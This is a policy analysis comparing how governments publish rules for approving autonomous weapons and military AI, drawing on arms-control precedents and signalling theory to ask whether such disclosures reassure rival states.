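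China declared in 2017 that it would speed up "military intelligentisation", as Goussac and Boulanin note. Its public statements about control are mostly diplomatic papers. In December 2021, one such paper urged all countries to keep weapons under human control, manage military AI by tiers and categories, and avoid immature technologies that could have serious consequences. Such tiers would amount to a set of triggers, but the paper did not describe any that China uses.

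A Chinese working paper for the UN talks in 2022 was more specific, describing unacceptable autonomous weapons as lethal, free of human intervention throughout their task, impossible to stop, indiscriminate, and able to learn in ways that exceed human expectations. If a weapon must have all five features, almost nothing qualifies. Even the version of the base-defence gun that selects people as targets would fall outside the definition, because it has a stop button.

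China also announces some of its procurement rules without giving much detail. New regulations on testing military equipment took effect in February 2022, and state media summarised their purpose. No known public document names the Chinese officials who approve autonomous weapons. China made its clearest commitment about who decides in November 2024, when Presidents Xi and Biden agreed that humans should keep control of nuclear weapons. Afina reports in *The Global Prism of Military AI Governance* that some experts saw this statement as a starting point for wider agreements.

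At the UN talks in 2023, Russia presented its armed forces' concept for developing and using weapons with AI. It accepts that humans must remain responsible for such weapons, but argues that each state should choose its own form of human control and that existing international law is sufficient. Like China, it has not publicly named the officials who approve these weapons or set criteria for extra review. Both countries wrote their papers for negotiations about what all states should do, so they are weak evidence of how either country's officials decide.

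### From commitments to contracts

A government may publish commitments but not apply them when it buys something. Goussac and Boulanin studied this problem using public documents, existing research, interviews and a workshop. They do not say how many interviews they conducted, and they chose their three national cases as illustrations, not as a representative sample.

Ukraine is the fastest of the three. Its state-backed Brave1 programme runs an online market where military units can choose from more than 1,000 products, including autonomous drones. Products reportedly need a legal and ethical review first, but few details of the review are public. Ukraine's digital ministry has also said it does not intend to regulate AI in defence. A government at war has good reasons for this, although allies that want to buy the same drones later would need to do more of the checks themselves.

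The US Replicator programme, announced in August 2023, aimed to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months. The Pentagon promised to follow Directive 3000.09 and its own ethical principles, but Goussac and Boulanin could not tell from public documents how officials would fit the required reviews into the shorter schedule.

The British procurement model of 2024 allows up to five years for equipment and three for digital programmes. It favours fielding a basic version early and improving it with experience. The model brings in experts to challenge assumptions at the start, but does not specify how the Ministry of Defence's commitments on responsible AI affect a purchase. Britain has made more progress on testing. In November 2025 the Defence AI Centre launched a trial platform that compares AI models against the ministry's benchmarks for performance, reliability, robustness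 and security.

The three countries are working more closely with suppliers, buying in repeated steps and trying new ways to check that AI works. Goussac and Boulanin think each change could help or harm responsible procurement. For example, if the army discusses its needs with the gun's supplier, it may learn that better radar would remove the need for an automatic mode. But the supplier may instead persuade it to buy whatever the company already sells. The study recommends that officials question whether they need AI at all, keep an independent capacity to test suppliers' claims, and make clear who is responsible for each decision.

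Afina's 2026 report for UNIDIR covers far more countries in less depth. It summarises five regional consultations held in 2025 in Seoul, Geneva, Islamabad, Nairobi and New York. Officials described their countries' policies, and people from industry, universities and civil society joined some sessions. The report usually doesn't identify which state said what, so readers cannot check most of the policies it describes. It is better evidence of governments' concerns than of how many have approval rules.

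Afina found more national strategies and frameworks than in a similar round of consultations in 2024. One state had a framework for evaluating whether defence AI is trustworthy, and another had set up a unit in its armed forces to check that military AI complies with the law of war. But several of the strategies officials cited are general AI policies that may apply only partly to the military.

Most of the states consulted expected to buy military AI from abroad rather than develop it. Participants from outside government wanted an international guideline to help these buyers tell companies what they expect, including what information companies should provide about tests and training data. They also wanted states to run tests, or at least authorise them, but pointed out that many developing countries lack the resources. A small country could copy Japan's checklist as easily as Japan borrowed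 the American toolkit, but it would have much more trouble finding people who can test a gun's classifier.

### What international texts ask states to disclose

In 2023, the United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. It contains ten measures, which Japan's Ministry of Defense reproduces in its guideline. One requires senior officials to oversee AI with "high-consequence applications", including weapons, but each state decides which officials are responsible and which applications count besides weapons. Another requires development methods to be transparent to "relevant defense personnel", so it helps a country's own testers but not its neighbours.

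In a passage after the ten measures, endorsing states undertake to make their commitment public and release "appropriate information" about how they carry it out. The declaration is not legally binding and sets no deadline or format for the release. The United Kingdom could cite JSP 936 as its disclosure, and another state could claim to have met the same commitment by publishing a single page of principles.

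Japan and 44 other countries had endorsed the declaration by November 2023, according to The Japan Times (2023). The total had reached 58 by December 2024, according to Japan's guideline. China, Russia and India were not among them.

The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) have drawn a different group of states. About 60 governments, including the United States and China, supported a call to action at the first summit in The Hague in 2023. A similar number endorsed the *Blueprint for Action* in Seoul in 2024, but China did not. Reuters reported that only 35 of the 85 countries at the third summit, in A Coruña in February 2026, endorsed its declaration. The signatories included the United Kingdom, France, Germany, South Korea and Ukraine, but not the United States or China.

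The 2026 declaration comes closer than the earlier texts to calling for published approval rules. It encourages states to share information about their national oversight arrangements where consistent with national security. A state could do this by describing who approves what, while keeping its test results secret. However, the national security exception is broad, and the states whose procedures would most interest rivals did not sign.

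United Nations resolutions have wider support but ask for less. In December 2023 the General Assembly adopted an Austrian proposal for a report on lethal autonomous weapons, and the UN asked governments for their views. Japan responded in May 2024 with a paper that became the basis for the requirements its 2025 guideline sets for the country's own projects.

A December 2024 resolution on military AI more broadly also sought governments' views, and passed by 159 votes to 2, with Russia and North Korea against. In late 2025 the United States joined Russia in voting against that year's resolution on autonomous weapons. Another 2025 resolution provided for informal discussions on military AI in Geneva in 2026. Goussac and Boulanin suggested states could use these discussions to compare procurement practices. Many of the governments Afina heard from preferred the UN to outside forums such as REAIM.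 None of these resolutions obliges a state to publish its approval rules.

### The documents compared

In this table, "none" means that the published document lacks the item. The government may still have an internal rule.

| Document | Minimum standard | Approving authority | Triggers | Results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Directive 3000.09 (2023) | "Sufficient confidence" from realistic tests; no figure | Three named officials at each stage | Autonomy, type of target, supervision and use | No public reports on reviews; some reports to Congress |
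| UK Ministry of Defence, JSP 936 (2024) | Each project sets its own targets | Named for each level of risk | Risk rating, with special attention to kinetic, novel and contentious uses; rating method not public | Yearly internal statements; public report on senior officers' work |
| Japan's Ministry of Defense, guideline (2025) | Nine requirements without figures | Review meetings, but no named official | AI output affects a destructive function | None |
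| NATO principles (2021) and strategy summary (2024) | General principles | None | None | None |
| Chinese papers (2021 and 2022) | General principles and five features of unacceptable weapons | None | Recommends tiers but does not define them | None |
| Russian paper (2023) | General principles | None | None | None |
| Political Declaration (2023) | Ten general measures | "Senior officials", chosen by each state | "High-consequence applications", including weapons | States release "appropriate information" |
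| REAIM declaration (2026) | General principles | None | None | States encouraged to share oversight arrangements |
| UN resolutions (2023 to 2025) | None | None | None | Governments invited to submit views |

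## Whether published policies build confidence

Governments publish approval rules partly because they hope rivals will judge them more accurately. For that to happen, officials in a rival government must read the policy, believe it, accept it as a guide to what the armed forces will do, and make a different decision as a result. Even if each step succeeded four times in five, all four would succeed only about 40% of the time.

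Suppose the base-defence gun shoots down a neighbouring country's helicopter near the border. The gun's owner has published a rule that the automatic mode may fire only at uncrewed aircraft. The neighbour's officials may know the rule only from a newspaper summary, or dismiss it as propaganda. They may accept that ministers meant it but doubt that a tired crew followed it. They may even believe the crew followed it and still retaliate because voters demand it.

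Before considering the published rule, the neighbour sees a 60% chance of a fault, a 20% chance that an officer ordered the shot, and a 20% chance that a secret policy lets the automatic mode fire at helicopters. It will retaliate if it puts the chance of hostile intent above 30%. The last two explanations both count as hostile intent, which makes the chance 40%, so it retaliates. If it fully believes the rule, it can dismiss the possibility of a secret policy. The chance of hostile intent then falls to 20 out of 80, or 25%, and the neighbour asks for an explanation first. But if the rule only halves its suspicion of a secret policy, the chance is 30 out of 90, or 33%, and it still retaliates. One drawback is that a neighbour that believes the rule will think a deliberate order more likely (25% instead of 20%), because it has ruled out one of the other explanations.

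### What makes a statement believable

Signalling theory deals mainly with belief. A statement is informative if a government that didn't mean it would be less likely to make it. In symbols,

*p′* = *pa* / [*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*]

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that a government is careful with its weapons, and careful governments publish a policy 90% of the time. If governments lose nothing by publishing and nobody punishes a breach, careless governments might publish 80% of the time, and a published policy raises the reader's estimate only to 53%. If fear of exposure reduces the rate among careless governments to 20%, the estimate rises to 82%.

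The risk of exposure will deter a careless government only if the expected penalty is larger than the gain from breaking the rule. If a ministry would gain 10 units by fielding a gun without a review and lose 40 in a scandal, the chance of discovery must be above 25% to deter it. If reviews are so secret that the chance is only 5%, the loss would have to be more than 200.

Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner apply four kinds of costly signal to AI in *Decoding Intentions* (2023), a report for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The political scientist James Fearon described two of them, tied hands and sunk costs, in 1997, and Kai Quek added the other two in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (2021).

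- **Tied hands** cost a government nothing unless it breaks its word. CSET's examples include policy statements and public commitments to test AI models.
- **Sunk costs** fall due at the start, whatever the government does later. Building a test range is one example.
- **Instalment costs** fall due later, again whatever the government does. Quek's example is the upkeep of a base in a country that the government has promised to defend.
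- **Reducible costs** also fall due at the start, but the government can recover some of the money later, depending on what it does. CSET suggests investment in AI models that people can interpret more easily.

Minimum standards, named approvers and triggers belong mainly in the first category, because writing and posting a document costs very little. They differ in how easily someone could prove a breach and in what kind of spending would make them more convincing.

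| Disclosure | How it ties the government's hands | Spending that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum standard | Critics can compare the gun's accidents or trial results with a published figure | A test range (sunk), and new trials after each software update (instalment) |
| Named approving authority | Legislators know whom to question after an accident | Salaries for reviewers who don't work for the programme (instalment) |
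| Trigger | Anyone who learns that a gun fires without an operator's command can ask whether officials reviewed it | A recorder in each gun, which makes later investigations cheaper (reducible) |

A vague standard barely constrains anyone. If a gun shot down three friendly helicopters in a year, a critic could show that it had broken a limit of one per gun every 1,000 years, but would find it much harder to show that testers had lacked "sufficient confidence".

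Foreign analysts can also check whether a government funds what it promises. In 2025 the Pentagon left Directive 3000.09 unchanged but cut most of the authorised civilian posts in its operational test office, and an analyst in Beijing could reasonably learn more from the cut than from the directive.

Spending doesn't prove good intentions either. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, point out that an aggressive state gains at least as much as a restrained one from appearing harmless, so it will pay the same sunk costs and then attack when it is ready. They are writing about a future in which AI might give the United States overwhelming power over its rivals. A state would be much less tempted to cheat over a base-defence gun, so a smaller penalty might be enough to deter it.

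### Who could punish a breach

Domestic critics are the most likely to try to hold a government to its published policies. But they need to know about a breach first, and the Brennan Center complains that how far military AI follows the law and other guardrails is often hidden from Congress and the public. Voters may not care much even if they find out. Patell and Guest doubt that Americans would punish a leader for breaking a promise to an adversary, particularly if the country seemed to gain from it. But they also cite a 2025 survey experiment by Takei, who concluded that the political damage from breaking a promise can make assurances credible.

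Courts could probably do little about a breach of the directive, because it might not violate any statute. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) argues for a statutory minimum of human involvement in lethal force. Breaching a statute would have more serious consequences, but someone would still have to discover the breach.

Allies have more direct power. A country that hosts American forces could refuse to let the gun operate on its territory if the army broke its own rules there. Suppliers could withhold updates if their contracts included the rules, but after the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic, few companies would want to try. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* suggests that governments and companies can send a powerful signal when their messages match, but in the Anthropic dispute, foreign readers saw the company and the Pentagon contradict each other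 in public.

Even a sincere promise may not last. Patell and Guest note that standard models treat a state's intentions as fixed, but in practice leaders and their aims change. The order to rewrite the directive showed how quickly an American president could reopen a policy that other countries relied on.

### Annual reports under the Biological Weapons Convention

Parties to the Biological Weapons Convention have exchanged information about their biological activities every year since 1987, which makes this the longest test of whether such disclosures build confidence. The convention has no inspectors. Its parties instead report on laboratories, defence programmes, unusual outbreaks, vaccine plants, past weapons programmes and relevant laws. The report on laws is the closest precedent for publishing the rules for approving military AI.

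Participation in the confidence-building measures of the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) was poor for decades but has recently improved. Shearer, Potter and colleagues (2024) found in *BWC confidence-building measures* that fewer than half of the parties filed a report in each year before 2021. A record 113 filed in 2024, according to CBW Events' *Confidence-building and transparency at WG6* (2025). By 12 September 2025, 108 of the 189 parties had filed that year's report, and the BWC Implementation Support Unit (2025), which administers the system, expected a new record.

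Some states want to file but find it difficult. At a United Nations (2025) meeting in Geneva, the unit's chief, Daniel Feakes, said that the responsible official often has no legal authority to demand information from other ministries. His unit had trained 1,888 people since 2022, and the number of parties that had never filed fell from 62 in 2020 to 35 in August 2025. A defence ministry would find it easier to share its approval rules because it already has them.

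States can restrict their reports to other parties, and about 65% of the reports received by August 2025 were restricted. The public could read 31 of the 104 reports that Shearer and colleagues counted for 2023. Universities and campaign groups cannot check the rest, even though many governments lack the staff to do it themselves.

Even governments that have access often don't read the reports. At a workshop in 2024, the unit polled about 60 officials who act as national contacts for the convention. Only 7%, or about four people, regularly looked at other countries' reports, while 34% did so sometimes, 30% hardly ever and 29% never. The sample wasn't representative, and intelligence analysts may read reports that these officials ignore. Still, a government that publishes its rules for approving military AI shouldn't assume that other countries' officials have read them.

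The reports have also been inaccurate about whether a country has a biological weapons programme, which matters most. The Soviet Union filed them in the late 1980s while secretly running a vast programme, which Russia acknowledged only in 1992. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs states that China has filed every year since 1989, but the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Cites Arms Control Compliance Concerns* reports that the US State Department found that China, Russia and North Korea had failed to comply with their commitments. The American finding doesn't prove a violation, but it shows that three decades of Chinese reports had not removed American suspicions.

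The system also has not kept the subject out of wider disputes. In 2022 Russia accused the United States of running military biological laboratories in Ukraine, which the United States and Ukraine denied. At talks in August 2026, Russia was still pressing for the reports to cover military laboratories abroad, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026).

Shearer and colleagues conclude that the reports have not meaningfully affected confidence in compliance. Feakes would probably answer that they were not designed to assess compliance, and CBW Events notes broad agreement that they contain too little detail for that. The 53 experts Shearer's team interviewed did find other benefits. Some valued the information on national laws because it showed how other governments approach biological security. Officials also learned about their own country's laboratories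 and gaps in its laws while preparing a report. Similarly, a defence ministry that had to write down who approves the gun might discover that nobody was responsible for approving its software updates.

In the unit's poll, about 77% of respondents thought it would be useful to discuss the reports together. Defence officials could easily do the same with approval rules, by explaining to each other who would have to approve a hypothetical gun and why. Readers would be less likely to misunderstand a rule after hearing its author apply it.

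### The Vienna Document and the cyber measures

The Vienna Document commits the 57 states of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) to exchange information every year about their forces, major weapons and defence plans. They must also announce large exercises in advance and accept some inspections. *The Vienna Document 2011 and Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (Miotto, 2025) explains that the agreement's measures also cover military spending, research and doctrine.

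Inspections make false reports riskier, but states can still exploit thresholds. In 2017 Russia and Belarus announced 12,700 troops for their Zapad exercise, just below the 13,000 at which they would have had to invite observers. Several NATO governments believed the true number was much higher. A ministry could exploit an approval trigger in the same way. The Daily Signal, an American conservative outlet, quotes an earlier State Department finding that Russia's selective implementation caused a "loss of transparency about Russian military activities". The State Department's April 2025 compliance report still had a section on Russia and the Vienna Document.

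The document failed its most serious test in February 2022, when Ukraine used the procedure for unusual military activities to ask Russia to explain the troops near the Ukrainian border. Russia did not answer and invaded later that month. The procedure could not restrain a government that had decided on war, although Russia's silence gave other states one more reason to expect an attack. Published rules for the gun might likewise help after an accidental shot, but they would not stop a planned one.

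The OSCE adopted 16 voluntary measures for cyber operations between 2013 and 2016, including exchanging doctrines, strategies and policies, and reporting vulnerabilities. Miotto, who works for the OSCE, calls them a successful model. Research he cites on cyber measures found that even rivals are likely to exchange doctrines, but unlikely to let each other observe exercises. This is encouraging for approval rules, which are more like doctrines than exercises.

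Rivals agreed to adopt the measures, but that is weak evidence that anyone behaved differently. Each state decides how much to share, so outsiders can't easily judge whether the information is complete or accurate. Russia and Ukraine both belonged to the OSCE when hackers cut electricity to parts of Ukraine in December 2015 and again a year later. The United States later charged Russian military intelligence officers over both attacks.

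### Direct evidence on military AI

There is very little direct evidence that published policies on military AI reassure rivals. No published survey or experiment appears to have measured how foreign officials react to Directive 3000.09 or to any other country's approval rules. Takei's experiment concerns assurances in general.

Researchers could test whether published policies build confidence by describing the helicopter incident to two groups of officials, showing only one group the gun's published rules, and asking both whether they would retaliate. To reliably detect a fall from 50% to 40% in the share who would retaliate, they would need nearly 400 people in each group. They would struggle to recruit that many officials from a rival's defence ministry, and students or ordinary voters might react differently.

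Evidence of foreign reactions to the directive itself is mostly anecdotal. Horowitz reported in 2025 that Pentagon officials, think tanks and various world leaders often cite an American requirement for a human in the loop, which doesn't exist. By then, the directive had been public for more than 12 years. These leaders knew of it, or at least of American policy, but misunderstood what it requires, so any confidence they drew from it was based partly on a mistake.

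Japan's use of the Pentagon's Responsible AI Toolkit is a clearer case of a published document changing what another government did. But Japan is an ally, and it was looking for technical help rather than judging American intentions.

China's military has paid close attention to what American AI can do. Patell and Guest quote a study of Chinese reactions to AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for playing the board game Go. It found that Chinese military researchers "consistently drew connections" between the company's capabilities and American state power. Since they treated a private company's program as evidence about a rival state, they might not find a statement about approval procedures very reassuring.

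The United States and China held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Romansky (2025), in *Lessons from the EU on Confidence-Building Measures around Artificial Intelligence*, counts their agreement that November on human control of nuclear weapons as progress. The agreement shows that rivals can endorse the same principle, but it contains no approval procedure. It is unclear from the short public summaries of the Geneva talks whether anyone discussed one there.

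A more basic difficulty is that American and Chinese officials may not mean the same thing by the same term. In unofficial talks between Brookings and Tsinghua University, experts from the two countries had to write parallel glossaries so that each side could understand the other's terms, as Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* explains. The gun, for example, counts as autonomous under the American directive but falls outside China's 2022 description of unacceptable autonomous weapons, so a Chinese official who read that the Pentagon had approved "autonomous weapons" might imagine something much more dangerous.

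### Objections and replies

A state can benefit from publishing its policies even when China and Russia release little in return, though publication can then look like a unilateral concession. Romansky reports that some states are unwilling to restrict themselves while rivals remain free to use AI as they like. Patell and Guest answer a similar complaint about restraint by arguing that a state benefits from reassuring its adversaries, because it would suffer losses even in a war it won. Likewise, if the published rule for the gun persuades the neighbour to ask questions before retaliating, the gun's owner benefits even if the neighbour publishes nothing.

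But the owner still learns nothing about the neighbour's guns. If each side's weapons account for half of all border incidents, one side's publication can help with only half of them. A government could therefore publish its basic procedure unconditionally and offer more detail, such as a confidential briefing on how it tests the gun, in return for similar information.

A second danger is that governments will publish policies for show, since a careless ministry can easily copy a careful one's rules. CSET warns that American statements about democratic AI could expose the country to charges of hypocrisy, but such charges hurt only if critics can point to a specific failure. More detailed rules make failures easier to identify, and yearly figures on reviews and exemptions would help more. A determined government could falsify the figures, as the Soviet Union did with its biological reports.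 In a democracy, it would also have to mislead auditors and legislators, which is harder but still possible.

False reassurance is more likely among the public and friendly governments than among rivals, who tend to assume the worst. Readers who know that senior officials review autonomous weapons may think those officials review all dangerous military AI. But decision-support software may fall outside the directive, and IAPS's *AI Decision Support Systems* warns that such a system can shape a decision before a human formally authorises the use of force. A legislator satisfied with the rules for autonomous weapons might never ask about software that chooses artillery targets.

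The remedy is to state a policy's limits as prominently as its requirements. The notice for the gun could include the sentence "These rules do not cover software that only recommends targets." That would help people who read the notice, but not those who read only the headlines. Horowitz's experience suggests that officials would have to keep correcting the headlines for years.

Honest publication may alarm a rival, and this is the hardest objection to answer. Someone who believed that the United States always required a human in the loop would learn from Directive 3000.09 that this is false, and that three officials can approve a gun that selects people as targets. Patell and Guest warn that other countries might read an update to the directive as a sign that the United States knew of new AI capabilities, and speed up their own programmes. A rival might also cite a permissive American rule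 to justify loosening its own.

Secrecy has its own risks, because a rival that can't read the rules may assume there are none. Suppose a neighbour believes that any officer can let an AI-controlled gun fire at people, when three senior officials must approve the weapon first. Publishing the rule would reassure the neighbour even though the rule is fairly permissive. If the neighbour had instead assumed that the gun could never fire at people, publishing the rule would alarm it. But the neighbour would probably find out anyway when the gun was used, and might then conclude that its owner had been hiding a hostile policy. A government can reduce the alarm by briefing its neighbours before it publishes a looser rule and explaining which weapons the change affects.
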